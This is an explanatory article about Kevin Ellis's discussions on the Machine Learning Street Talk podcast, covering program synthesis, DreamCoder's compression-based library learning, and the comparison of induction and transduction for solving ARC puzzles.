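# Kevin Ellis on Machine Learning Street Talk: abstraction, library learning and generalization

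## What did Ellis discuss on the podcast, and what problem was he trying to solve?

Kevin Ellis is an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University. He works on program synthesis, in which a computer finds a program that meets a specification, often just a few examples of inputs and outputs. He also uses programs as models of how people learn, and his doctorate, from MIT in 2020, was in cognitive science. Welleck, in *Kevin Ellis*, talked with him on the podcast The Thesis Review about his thesis, *Algorithms for Learning to Induce Programs*, a title that also describes most of his later work. His best-known system is DreamCoder, which learns to solve problems by writing programs. *DreamCoder*, by Ellis, Wong and colleagues, starts from the idea that experts solve problems well because they have good languages for thinking about them.

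In spring 2025 Ellis appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk, an interview podcast about AI, cognitive science and philosophy of mind. Tim Scarfe runs it, and Keith Duggar appears regularly. Both of Ellis's conversations there included Zenna Tavares, a co-founder of the non-profit Basis Research Institute. Tavares has a similar intellectual background to Ellis. When he appeared on The TWIML AI Podcast's *Inverse Programming for Deeper AI with Zenna Tavares*, he was a doctoral student at MIT, in both brain and cognitive sciences and the computer science laboratory, studying how to run programs in reverse, from an output back to the inputs that could have produced it.

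The panel came out on 23 March 2025 and lasts 31 minutes. Its third member was François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras and designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that Ellis and many others use as a test. Chollet had also been a guest in January, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Francois Chollet* (2025), a long interview about ARC. The interview with Ellis and Tavares alone followed on 8 April and lasts 77 minutes. It is called "How Machines Learn to Ignore the Noise" on the audio feed and "Why Program Synthesis Is Next" on YouTube, so it is easy to count twice. A 35-second clip of Ellis on compositionality is listed between the panel and the interview in the channel's video list, which begins with Machine Learning Street Talk's *Are We Just Machines?*.

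Ellis does not seem to have returned to the show. No later episode in the audio feed, up to 2 November 2026, has his name in its title, but the feed is incomplete because it lacks the March panel. On 7 April 2026, he gave a 48-minute interview about DreamCoder on *Abstract Synthesis*, a podcast from Ndea, the AI lab that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop.

The topics that Machine Learning Street Talk lists for Ellis's two conversations do not include AI risk, so they are no basis for attributing a position on it to him. The show often covers the subject. Nine days before the Ellis interview, it released an episode with Connor Leahy, who campaigns about the danger of human extinction from AI.

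According to the show's description of the interview, Ellis and Tavares argued that the next wave of AI needs to learn as people do, from small amounts of data, by building abstract models and actively trying things out. They contrasted this with passive pattern matching at scale. An abstraction here is a simpler description that keeps what matters for a task and drops the rest, as a subway map keeps the order of the stations but drops the distances between them. Both guests regard abstraction as the key unsolved problem, and the audio title, about ignoring the noise, refers to dropping what doesn't matter. A few months later, in *Mental Programs in Humans and Machines*, a seminar at Harvard's Kempner Institute, Ellis (2025) gave the everyday example of someone with a new appliance, webpage or toy. Within tens of minutes, that person can learn how it works, and can then use it for new purposes,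 make sense of similar devices and explain it to someone else.

In the abstract of a talk at Princeton, Ellis called a human-like machine learner a very distant, long-term goal. The practical problems he listed for the near term were language learning, scene understanding and programming by examples.

### Programs from examples

Programming by examples is the simplest case of program synthesis. A user supplies a few inputs and the outputs they should produce, and the computer searches for a program that turns each input into its output. Much classical work in the field starts instead from a logical specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do. Examples are far easier to supply than a specification, but they constrain the program less.

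The synthesizer builds its programs from primitives, which are its basic operations. Suppose it has five for lists of numbers: sort the list in ascending order, reverse it, double every number, add one to every number, and drop the first number. The user wants a program that turns [3, 1, 2] into [6, 4, 2] and [5, 9, 4] into [18, 10, 8]. A simple synthesizer tries all five one-step programs, then all 25 two-step programs, and none works. Among the 125 three-step programs, it finds "sort, reverse, double". Sorting the first list gives [1, 2, 3], reversing that gives [3, 2, 1], and doubling gives [6, 4, 2]. The same steps turn the second list into [18, 10, 8], so the synthesizer accepts the program and can run it on any new list. Ellis calls this approach induction. Transduction means predicting the new answer directly, without writing down a rule.

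ARC puzzles, which Chollet introduced in 2019, are programming by examples with colored grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, an input and its output, and then a further input on its own. The solver has to infer the rule from the pairs and produce the missing output with every cell right. Since the rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, a solver gains little by memorizing old ones. Here is a small invented puzzle, in which each digit stands for a color and 0 for an empty cell:

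```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

1 0 0     0 0 1      3 3 0     0 3 3      5 0 0     ? ? ?
2 0 0  →  0 0 2      0 0 4  →  4 0 0      0 5 6  →  ? ? ?
1 0 0     0 0 1      0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 5     ? ? ?
```

At least three rules fit the first pair alone. The output could be the input mirrored left to right, the input rotated 180 degrees, or the input with its colored column moved two cells to the right. Only the mirror rule also fits the second pair, so the missing rows are 0 0 5, then 6 5 0, then 5 0 0.

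How hard this is for a synthesizer depends on its primitives. If "reverse each row" is one of them, the solution is one step. If not, the synthesizer must build it from smaller operations: go through the rows, go through the cells of each row, and copy the cell in column *j* to column 4 − *j*. The rule is the same in both cases, but the second program is harder to find, mainly because it is much longer.

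At the time of the podcast, Knoop and Chollet were running ARC Prize, a competition with a target score of 85% on the ARC benchmark. The previous October, in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024), they had argued that deep learning would not be enough and that program synthesis could supply what was missing. During 2024, the best score on the competition's private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%, and Ellis shared a best-paper award for work on the benchmark.

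### What combining parts buys, and what it costs

The mirror puzzle needs one operation. Many puzzles need several in combination, and this is where Ellis's problem begins. Compositionality, the subject of the short clip, means building complex ideas or programs by combining simpler parts. Give a synthesizer 50 primitives and let it chain them in sequences of six. It has 50 choices at each of six steps, so the number of possible programs is

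50 × 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 50⁶ = 15,625,000,000.

Fifty definitions therefore cover about 15.6 billion programs. A learner that can mirror a grid and recolor a shape can also mirror and then recolor, even if it has not encountered that combination before. Ellis (2023) made a similar case for composition in the abstract of a New York University talk, *Compositional Learning for Concepts and Perception*, arguing that a learner that builds new knowledge from old can generalize systematically and carry its expertise from one task to another.

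The 15.6 billion possible programs are also the candidates a learner has to search. Ellis writes in his abstract that once concepts combine freely, the number of possible concepts explodes, and it becomes hard to tell which of them the learner should adopt. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length. With *b* primitives and *d* steps there are *b* to the power *d* sequences, so each further step multiplies the total by *b*. The figures below show how long the search would take with 50 primitives on a computer that can test a million programs a second.

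| Steps in the program | Possible programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | an eighth of a second |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 4.3 hours |
| 7 | 781 billion | 9 days |
| 8 | 39 trillion | 15 months |
| 10 | 98 quadrillion | about 3,100 years |

So a faster computer helps surprisingly little. One that is 50 times as fast reaches programs one step longer in the same time.

These counts are rough. They are too high in that they include sequences that make no sense, such as sorting a color, and many that do the same thing. In the list example, "sort, reverse, double" is equivalent to "sort, double, reverse" and to "double, sort, reverse", and a good synthesizer avoids testing all three. The counts are also too low, because real programs are rarely simple chains. If each of the 50 primitives takes two inputs, six of them can nest in 132 different shapes, which raises the total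 to about two trillion, even before counting the choices of input at the bottom. Pruning can remove many of the redundant and meaningless programs, but the growth usually remains exponential.

Even if search were instant, Ellis's worry about what exactly to learn would remain, because several programs may fit the same examples. The mirror puzzle had three candidates after one pair. It also has a worthless one that no number of pairs can rule out, a program that stores every output it has seen and returns a blank grid for anything new. A synthesizer needs a basis for choosing the mirror rule instead. One common basis is to prefer shorter programs, and the mirror rule is shorter than a program that must spell out every stored cell. The algorithm Ellis described at Princeton is Bayesian, so it expresses such preferences as probabilities. A program's probability depends on how well it accounts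 for the examples and on how plausible it was before they were seen.

Plausibility can guide the search as well as judge its results. One of the two advances Ellis announced in the 2023 abstract was using pretrained neural networks to find the right combination of concepts in abstract problems about natural numbers and sets. Suppose, for illustration, that a network can cut the 50 primitives to a shortlist of five at every step. The six-step search then shrinks from 15.6 billion programs to 5⁶, or 15,625, a millionth as many. But the network may leave out a primitive the program needs. If each shortlist has a 90% chance of containing the right primitive, and the chances are independent, all six shortlists will contain the right one only about 53% of the time.

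The other advance concerned perception. An ARC puzzle consists of cells with definite colors, but a camera produces raw pixels, and a learner has to get from pixels to objects before it has anything to combine. Tavares had raised a version of the question of where these parts come from in *Compositional with Kevin Ellis, Judith Fan, Brenden Lake, Josh Tenenbaum*, a panel at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. As moderator, Tavares asked the panelists whether compositionality is something in the world that we try to extract or something in our minds that we impose on it.

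Ellis's work on people suggests that a fixed list of 50 formal operations is at best a crude picture of human thought. In the Kempner seminar he presented results suggesting that knowledge written in natural language explains human learning better than knowledge written in a specially designed formal language. Explaining how people infer rules took probabilistic machinery in addition to large language models. Natural language probably helps by guiding the search for rules, because a model trained on a lot of text can partly predict which rules people find natural. It doesn't shrink the space of candidates, since a sentence can combine ideas at least as freely as a chain of grid operations.

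The remaining way to shrink the search is to choose better primitives, which Ellis had singled out early on. In *Kevin Ellis Talk*, an address to a workshop on computer-assisted programming, he named two challenges for anyone who builds a synthesizer: designing a language that is specialized yet expressive, and designing a search that can cope with it. The choice of language affects the size of the search. Adding a 51st primitive makes the six-step search about 13% larger, from 15.6 to 17.6 billion programs, with no benefit if the new operation is useless. But if it does in one step what used to take three, a program that needed six steps now needs four. There are only 51⁴, or about 6.8 million, programs of that length, some 2,300 times fewer than in the original search with 50 primitives. A person who knew the domain could pick such operations by hand, one domain at a time. Ellis wanted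 the machine to discover them in the programs it had already written.

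## How does DreamCoder turn compression into abstraction?

DreamCoder builds abstractions by taking reusable functions from programs that solved earlier problems and adding them to its primitives, a process called library learning. It starts with a set of problems from one domain, typically 100 to 200, and a basic programming language that could in principle express all the solutions. It ends with a larger language and a neural network that guides the search for new programs.

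Ellis and colleagues explain that some of the problems given to DreamCoder must be easy enough to solve in the basic language, and that the functions that help with those must also help with the hard ones. Combining easy list problems with hard graph problems would not work, because what the system learned on the lists would not help with the graphs.

### Waking, abstracting, dreaming

DreamCoder works in cycles of one wake phase and two sleep phases. In the wake phase it takes a batch of problems and searches for programs that solve them. In one example from Ellis and colleagues, the program must turn [7, 2, 3] into [4, 3, 8] and [3, 8] into [9, 4], which it can do by reversing the list and adding one to every number. A neural network uses these input-output pairs to estimate how likely each function in the library is to appear in the solution. The search then tests programs from most to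 least probable until it runs out of time. DreamCoder keeps the five best solutions for each problem.

In the abstraction phase it looks for something those solutions share. Suppose it has solved "double every number" and "subtract one from every number" in a language so basic that each program must work through the list by calling itself:

```
Double every number                  Subtract one from every number

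if the list is empty, return it      if the list is empty, return it
otherwise take the first number n    otherwise take the first number n
and put n + n in front of            and put n − 1 in front of
the result for the rest              the result for the rest
```

The programs are nearly identical, but they differ in the middle, so looking for a repeated stretch of code would miss most of what they have in common. DreamCoder therefore refactors them, rewriting each program in other forms that do the same thing. One of those forms separates out the differing part, *f*, and the rest becomes "apply *f* to every number", where *f* is doubling in one program and subtracting one in the other. DreamCoder adds this shared part to its library. Programmers know it as *map*, a standard function in many languages.

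Each program in this example has about 100 trillion refactorings. DreamCoder can search them because it stores their common parts only once, in a graph of about a million nodes that takes minutes to compute. It also allows at most three rewriting steps, since the computation required grows exponentially with that limit.

The dreaming phase trains the network. A hundred or so problems are too few for that, so DreamCoder invents more. It assembles random programs from the library, runs them on inputs taken from the real problems and records the outputs. Each run gives a new problem with a known solution, and the network learns to work backwards from the problem to the program. Its training is split evenly between these dreams and the real problems that DreamCoder has solved.

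DreamCoder searches for the best solution to each dreamed problem and trains the network on that solution, whereas older wake-sleep methods train the network to recover the program that produced the dream. If the random program was "reverse, reverse, double", the network learns to answer "double". It also learns to settle on one of several equivalent programs, such as the three equivalent orderings of "sort, reverse, double", so the search spends less time on duplicates.

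Each phase improves the next. A better library produces richer dreams, which train a better network. The network then finds more solutions in the next wake phase, which gives the abstraction phase more to compress.

### The price of a function

DreamCoder needs a rule for deciding which shared fragments deserve a name. It looks for the library *L* that maximizes

P[*L*] × ∏ₓ max_ρ ( P[*x* | ρ] × P[ρ | *L*] ).

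Here *x* is a problem that DreamCoder has solved, and ρ (rho) is any refactoring of its solution. The terms are:

- P[*L*] is the prior probability of the library, which is lower the longer its definitions are.
- P[*x* | ρ] is the probability that the program produces the data in the problem. For input-output examples it is 1 if the program gets them all right and 0 if it doesn't.
- P[ρ | *L*] is the probability of getting that program by picking functions at random from the library. It falls with every extra function the program uses.
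- max_ρ picks the best refactoring of each solution, and ∏ₓ multiplies the results for all the problems.

Maximizing this product amounts to compression. In information theory, the most efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an item with probability *p*. So the most probable library is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the library and all the solutions written with it.

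Shorter descriptions also speed up search, because each bit saved halves the number of programs to test. The 51st primitive described earlier, which replaces three steps with one, shortens a six-step program by about 11 bits.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose three solutions of 12 symbols each share a six-symbol fragment. Written out in full, they take 36 symbols. Giving the fragment a one-symbol name shortens each solution to seven symbols, and the definition adds six, for a total of 27. If only one solution contains the fragment, naming it raises the total from 12 to 13, because the definition adds six symbols and the name removes only five. Two uses are enough to reduce the total, from 24 to 20. A two-symbol fragment would need three uses before naming it reduced the total.

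In the 2021 version of the paper, Ellis and colleagues add a setting, λ, for how heavily the length of the definitions counts. At λ = 3, the six-symbol definition would add 18 to the total, bringing it to 39, and DreamCoder would leave the three programs unchanged. Each function also has a weight that controls how often programs use it, and the score includes a penalty for every weight, which keeps the library small, as the penalty for length does.

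### What the experiments found

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains. The list domain had 218 problems with 15 examples each, split evenly between training and testing. DreamCoder built about 20 new functions, many of them on top of earlier ones. It first learned *filter*, which keeps the items that meet a condition. It used *filter* to find the largest number in a list, then used that function to find the *n*th largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. The sorting program needs five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. In the starting language the same program takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

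DreamCoder can be compared with other program synthesizers on text editing. It trained on 128 automatically generated problems and was then tested on 108 from a 2017 competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% after, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. The best competitor, CVC4, had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem. With the same time and processors, DreamCoder solved 84.3%. The competition supplied a different hand-made set of primitives for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one library that it had learned.

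In other domains, the functions are recognizable as concepts. From 160 line drawings, DreamCoder learned routines for polygons, circles and spirals, and one for radial symmetry that takes another drawing program as input. From 107 towers of toy blocks, it learned arches, staircases and bridges. Given numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it first built vector operations and then a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force. It learned 93% of these laws and identities.

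To test whether compression was responsible for these results, Ellis and colleagues removed parts of the system. One version had no network and no dreaming, and another could not add functions to the library. They also compared the full system with an earlier method that compressed solutions without refactoring them, and with a plain search that ran for 24 hours per problem and tested up to 400 million programs. The full system solved the most unseen problems in every domain they compared. The gap was widest in drawing and tower building, where it solved nearly all the problems and no alternative solved more than 60%.

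In the most telling comparison, DreamCoder did better than a version that also had a growing library but stored whole solutions as new functions, without compression. So the gain came partly from choosing the right pieces of solutions to store, at least when the test problems resemble the training ones. Ellis and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.79 between how deeply functions in the library build on one another and how many problems the system solves. This is weaker evidence, because both would rise during training anyway.

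### Knowing what to ignore

According to the show's description of the April 2025 interview, Ellis explained that the system dreams up programs, runs them, learns to infer programs from their outputs, and then wakes up and lets real-world failures adjust its dreams. In the published system, though, mainly successes adjust the dreams, because the dreams come from the library and the library is built from programs that worked. A problem that DreamCoder can't solve adds no program to the library or the dreams until a later cycle solves it.

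For both guests, abstraction meant knowing what to ignore. *Map* is a partial example. It keeps the procedure for going through a list and leaves open what happens to each number. But a program rewritten to use *map* still has to supply that detail, and its output stays the same. DreamCoder's compression of programs loses nothing, unlike a subway map, which leaves out distances.

DreamCoder comes closer to ignoring details when a program only has to make the data probable. In one experiment, it saw strings such as $5.70, $2.80 and $7.60 and found a pattern that kept the format but not the particular digits, so it could also generate $2.40 and $3.30. Still, Ellis and colleagues chose problems with crisp symbolic solutions, and they say handling more pervasive noise is a key challenge for the field.

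The description credits Tavares with an account of how much to ignore, based on resource rationality. Resource rationality concerns how a rational agent should act when its cognitive resources are limited, as one of the researchers behind the idea explains in Edge's *Humans*. For Tavares, the right level of abstraction depends on how much computation is available and which tasks are likely to come up. A subway map is ideal for planning a change of trains, but it doesn't reliably show whether two stations are within walking distance. A detailed street map would work for both tasks but take longer to read, so the choice between them depends on the trips you expect to make.

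By this standard, DreamCoder's objective leaves out a lot. It measures how concisely a library can express solutions to past problems, but doesn't account for which problems are likely to come next or how long programs take to run. A good score therefore predicts usefulness only to the extent that future problems resemble past ones.

### When compression picks the wrong functions

DreamCoder can only compress solutions it has already found, and finding them can take a lot of computing time. In its hardest test of learning from scratch, it started with little more than recursion and a few list operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It solved all 20 introductory programming problems and rediscovered much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, but this took about five days on 64 processors, or roughly a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues concluded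 that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and they preferred to start with richer built-in knowledge.

DreamCoder can also add a function because it shortens old solutions, even if the function only enlarges the search for new ones. Adding 20 such functions to 50 primitives would make a six-step search about 7.5 times as large. The network can offset this by giving them low probabilities, but it can also cancel the benefit of a good function. Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth (2023), in *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge*, describe a case where a problem has several solutions. If the new function shortens some of them while the network steers the search toward the others, the search gets no easier.

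They also point to the opposite error, where compression leaves out a useful function. An unsolved problem has no solution to compress, so a function crucial to solving it may appear too rarely in the existing solutions to save more space than its definition takes up. Citing Chollet, they argue that preparing for an uncertain future often conflicts with compressing what worked in the past.

Their alternative, dream decompiling, gets new functions from the network. The network has learned which combinations of functions tend to solve which kinds of problem, and can apply this to problems DreamCoder hasn't solved yet. The simplest version adds the combinations that the network gives the highest average probability across problems. But this favors small combinations, because a larger one is always less probable than its parts, and it doesn't determine how many functions to add.

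A better version estimates how much of the difficulty of writing a program would disappear if a fragment came free:

benefit = *n* × log *q*(*f*) / log *q*(ρ),

where *q*(*f*) and *q*(ρ) are the probabilities that the network generates the fragment and the whole program, and *n* is the number of times the fragment appears in it. Suppose a program costs 10 bits under the network and the fragment accounts for six of them. The benefit is 0.6. If the rest of the program cost 18 bits instead of four, the benefit would be only 0.25, since the program would stay hard to find even with the fragment in the library. The method combines such values over many problems and programs into a probability that adding the fragment will help. If a good addition gains as much as a bad one loses, the fragment goes in when that probability is at least one half.

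This estimate is optimistic because it ignores how much a new function slows the rest of the search. It also relies on a network trained partly on DreamCoder's own dreams, so a mistaken preference could reinforce itself. Even so, DreamCoder mastered domains faster and generalized better with this change, particularly when it had few solutions to learn from. Compression should be weakest then, because fragments have had little chance to recur. Palmarini discussed the method and its possible use on ARC in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Decompiling Dreams* (2024), about six months before Ellis appeared on the show.

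### Language models in place of the library

According to the show's description, by the time of the interview the modern version had replaced the explicit library with in-context learning over code that a language model writes. In in-context learning, the model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The loop of proposing programs, running them and refining the next proposals stays the same. Ellis and colleagues partly anticipated this change in 2020, when they suggested that future systems might start from something as rich as the standard library of a modern programming language, which a language model trained on code has already learned.

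Other researchers kept the explicit library and had a language model write it. Two such systems reportedly improved results in mathematics, and Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether the libraries were the reason. One of the systems, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proved statements that later proofs can use. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had stored, only about 6% appeared in the model's prompt in the final, successful attempts, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. Matching lemmas by name alone, to allow for small edits, raised that count from one to six.

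The other system, TroVE, writes Python programs for mathematics problems. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 test questions, its final libraries held 15 functions. Two of these contributed to later correct answers, three times in all. One tested whether a number is prime and the other whether it is a perfect square.

They then switched reuse off. LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer when it could not share anything between problems, though this test covered just 12 problems, in two trials. TroVE normally makes 15 attempts at each question, five of them using the library, and takes a majority vote. When it made all 15 attempts without the library, it did better in three of the four subjects tested, significantly so in two. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues attribute most of LEGO-Prover's original gains to retrying failed steps, and most of TroVE's to voting. A follow-up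 on LEGO-Prover, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), tried various models and again found no direct reuse of lemmas, which seemed too specific to help with any other problem.

These findings don't carry over directly to DreamCoder, which adds a function only if it shortens the solutions already found. It would reject a lemma used only once, because defining the lemma adds more length than it saves, just as naming a fragment that occurred once raised the total from 12 symbols to 13. The two studies strengthen the case for a compression test, since the libraries built by language models filled up with entries that such a test would reject.

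They also help explain why Ellis could do without an explicit library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions used to test TroVE were too varied to reward new functions, and that Python's standard libraries already contained most of the functions the questions shared. A learned library adds little on such problems. DreamCoder's block towers were different because its starting language had no function for an arch.

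## Is it better to find a rule or to predict the answer directly?

DreamCoder works by induction, which means it looks for a rule that explains the examples. In 2024, Ellis's group compared induction with transduction, which predicts the answer directly, by training neural networks to solve ARC puzzles each way. According to the show's description, the April 2025 interview centered on this comparison.

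*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines the two methods formally. In its notation, *x*_train and *y*_train are a puzzle's example inputs and outputs, *x*_test is the test input and *y*_test is the missing output.

- **Transduction:** a network assigns a probability *t*(*y*_test | *x*_train, *y*_train, *x*_test) to every possible output grid. The system answers with the most probable one it can find.
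- **Induction:** a network assigns a probability *i*(*f* | *x*_train, *y*_train, *x*_test) to every program *f*. The system samples a fixed number of programs, discards those for which *f*(*x*_train) differs from *y*_train, and runs a surviving program on *x*_test.

### One puzzle, two ways

Here is one of the three examples from an ARC puzzle. G stands for gray, B for blue, R for red and a dot for black.

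```
Example                      Test

G . .     B R . . . .        . . .     ? ? ? ? ? ?
. G .     R B . . . .        . G .     ? ? ? ? ? ?
. . G  →  . . B R . .        G G G  →  ? ? ? ? ? ?
          . . R B . .                  ? ? ? ? ? ?
          . . . . B R                  ? ? ? ? ? ?
          . . . . R B                  ? ? ? ? ? ?
```

Each gray cell becomes a two-by-two checkerboard of blue and red, and each black cell becomes a black square of the same size. The answer therefore has one checkerboard in the middle and three along the bottom.

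A transductive network writes out the 36 cells of the answer, color by color, while an inductive network writes a program. In the sample that Li and colleagues give, the program goes through the input cell by cell, and wherever it finds gray it paints the four matching cells of the output. The system runs the program on all three example inputs, finds that the results match the example outputs, and then runs it on the test input. The comment at the top of the program wrongly describes the rule as a diagonal pattern that repeats to fill the grid, but this does no harm because the check runs only the code.

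Suppose both networks mix up blue and red. The program gets the first example wrong, so the system discards the program and tries another. The predicted grid contains the same mistake, but the system can't detect it without the correct grid, which it doesn't have. The system could hide one example and check whether the network predicts it correctly, but that would test the network in general, not this particular answer.

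However, transduction always produces an answer, while induction produces none if no sampled program fits the examples. So Li and colleagues combine them, using induction if at least one program fits and transduction otherwise.

About 9% of the programs that passed the check by fitting every example still got the test output wrong. In about half of the puzzles where this happened, most of the programs that passed were correct, so a majority vote would have given the right answer.

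### The same network and the same puzzles

To train the networks, Li and colleagues needed far more puzzles than ARC contains. They began by writing Python solutions to 100 of its training puzzles by hand. Each solution, or "seed", has a description in English, a function that turns an input into its output, and a function that generates new inputs at random. Each seed needs its own input generator because a grid that suits one rule may be useless for another. For instance, a rule about filling enclosed areas needs grids with enclosed areas.

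A language model then recombined the descriptions into new ones and wrote code for each, using the most similar seeds as a guide. Running the code produced the grids. Li and colleagues filtered out puzzles whose rule gave different results on different runs or always returned the input unchanged. The programs could use any Python code, plus a hand-written library for tasks such as detecting symmetry. Li and colleagues suggest a future version could expand this library automatically, as DreamCoder does.

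Both networks began as copies of the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model. One learned to write the output grids and the other to write the programs. The table shows how many of ARC's 400 public evaluation puzzles they solved, with two tries at each. Two rows include test-time training, which updates the transductive network's weights on a puzzle's examples before it tries to solve that puzzle.

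| Training puzzles | Programs sampled per puzzle | Induction | Transduction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 2,048 | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000, descriptions by GPT-4 | 2,048 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 30.5% | 19.3% | 37.5% |
| 200,000, with test-time training | 10,000 | 30.5% | 29.8% | 43.3% |
| 400,000, with test-time training and reranking | 20,000 | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |

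Neither induction nor transduction scored higher in every comparison. Induction went from slightly behind to slightly ahead when a stronger language model wrote the puzzle descriptions, and test-time training later let transduction catch up. Writing more seeds by hand soon stopped raising the scores, but generating more puzzles from the same seeds kept raising them.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a best combined score of 54.4% in the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Tavares joined as an author for the update, which reached 56.8%.

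That is close to the 60.2% that an average person scores, though the best person scored 97.8%. When Li and colleagues sorted the puzzles into five groups by how many people solved them, the models did better than people on the hardest group and worse on the easiest. They explain that some rules are simple to write in Python but hard for a person to see, while the researchers' puzzle generator never produces some other rules that people find obvious. So a near-human score doesn't mean that the system reasons as people do.

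Li and colleagues used ConceptARC, a collection in which each puzzle illustrates a single concept, to see which puzzles suit each method. Induction was better at counting, while transduction was better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. Transduction also did well on the collection as a whole. They think induction lost its main advantage, the ability to combine concepts, because each puzzle has only one. This explanation agrees with Ellis's emphasis on compositionality, but they didn't test it separately.

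### Do the two methods really solve different puzzles?

According to the show's description, Ellis and Tavares called the two approaches complementary in the interview. They said systematic symbolic search solves some problems, neural intuition solves others, and combining them works better than using either alone.

The success of the combination is weak evidence for this, because any two systems with different errors can gain from being combined. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first ARC contest, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%. All of them used induction, through some form of brute-force program search, so combining them would have more than doubled the best score.

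Li and colleagues dealt with this problem by training many inductive and many transductive networks from different random starting points. Networks of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, with much less overlap between the two kinds. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 0.4% of the time. Both kinds had the same architecture and training puzzles, so the split must come from what the networks learned to write.

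The size of the split depends on the training. In the first row of the table, the two methods solved at most about 5% of the puzzles in common (11.1 + 13.5 − 19.5), so more than half of the puzzles each one solved were puzzles the other did not solve. The same calculation for the last row gives at most about 24%, or up to nearly two-thirds of the puzzles induction solved. Some of this increase is expected, because two methods that solve more of the same 400 puzzles will overlap more. But Li and colleagues also point out that, in theory, the two networks should converge with unlimited training data. The last row is also a less controlled comparison, because 100,000 of its training puzzles went only to the transductive network.

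The amount of search matters even more. The full system needed more compute than the contest's hardware could provide, so Li and colleagues entered a version that skipped test-time training and sampled only a few hundred programs per puzzle. On the public puzzles, induction fell to 14%, compared with 32% for transduction. On the 100 private puzzles, induction solved 4 and transduction solved 18. Combining them solved 19, one more than transduction alone.

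Chollet and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from the 2024 contest as a whole that only a combination of methods can compete for the top score. They put the best entries that used only one method at around 40%. Their account of the leading entries doesn't fit this well. They describe both the top entry, by MindsAI (55.5%), and the best open-source entry, by the ARChitects (53.5%), as language models with test-time training, and they don't mention a search for programs in either. If those descriptions are complete, transduction alone scored well above 40%.

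A team led by Ekin Akyürek provides better evidence. Its test-time training solved 47.1% of the public puzzles by itself and 61.9% when combined with both of Li and colleagues' networks. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of induction, because the combined system also started from a better transductive network. Chollet and colleagues list one of the team's test-time-trained models at 53%, so roughly nine of the 15 extra points may be due to the programs.

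### What test-time training changed

A puzzle has only a few examples, so test-time training also uses variations of them. In effect it builds a slightly different network for each puzzle. In Li and colleagues' largest experiment, this raised transduction from 29.1% to 39.3%. Reranking, which presents the puzzle in several altered versions and picks the most probable answer across all of them, then raised it to 43%.

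Test-time training and reranking give transduction some of the advantages of induction. Test-time training uses the examples to correct the network, much as induction uses them to rule out wrong programs. Reranking is a rough substitute for the check that transduction lacks, since an answer that changes when the puzzle is rotated is probably wrong.

Chollet and colleagues regard test-time training and program search as two forms of the same thing, because both recombine existing building blocks to fit a new puzzle. Program search makes deep combinations of a few general operations, while test-time training makes shallow combinations of the vast number of specialized ones stored in a network's weights. According to the show's description of the March panel, Chollet similarly explained that test-time training and the iterative writing of programs both let a static model adapt to something new.

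It is less clear how badly transduction does without this adaptation. Chollet and colleagues write that no such system scores above 11%, but Li and colleagues report that theirs scored 18% on the private puzzles.

### When spelling out the rule makes things worse

The show's description also links the split between the two methods to cognitive science findings on when explicit reasoning helps and when it hurts. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), one of the episode's references, tests this on language models. It compares models that answer at once with models that first reason step by step, using six tasks on which people do worse if they think in words.

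Reasoning clearly hurt the models on three of the tasks:

- In the first, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar and had to judge whether a new string followed it too. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first, where guessing would give 50%.
- In the second, the model had to pick out a face it had just seen from five similar ones. All six models did worse with reasoning, though for one of them the drop was not statistically significant.
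- In the third, the model had to learn the labels of ten vehicles by going through the list repeatedly, with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique color, so it was enough to memorize which color had which label. GPT-4o needed about three passes when it answered directly and more than 12 when it reasoned. With reasoning it got stuck at around eight vehicles out of ten, probably because it kept returning to the rule that was 80% right.

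In the published version, Liu and colleagues report that reasoning had mixed effects on the other three tasks. For instance, it greatly improved GPT-4o's ability to spot contradictions.

The face task resembles the ConceptARC result in that explicit description does badly at a perceptual task. Otherwise the parallel with induction is loose. Liu and colleagues' models reasoned in words, and nothing tested their reasoning against the examples. An inductive ARC solver would have run the 80% rule on all ten vehicles, found two errors and rejected the rule. The strings of letters came from a small formal grammar that a short program could express exactly, so explicit reasoning failed there because the models didn't find the rule.

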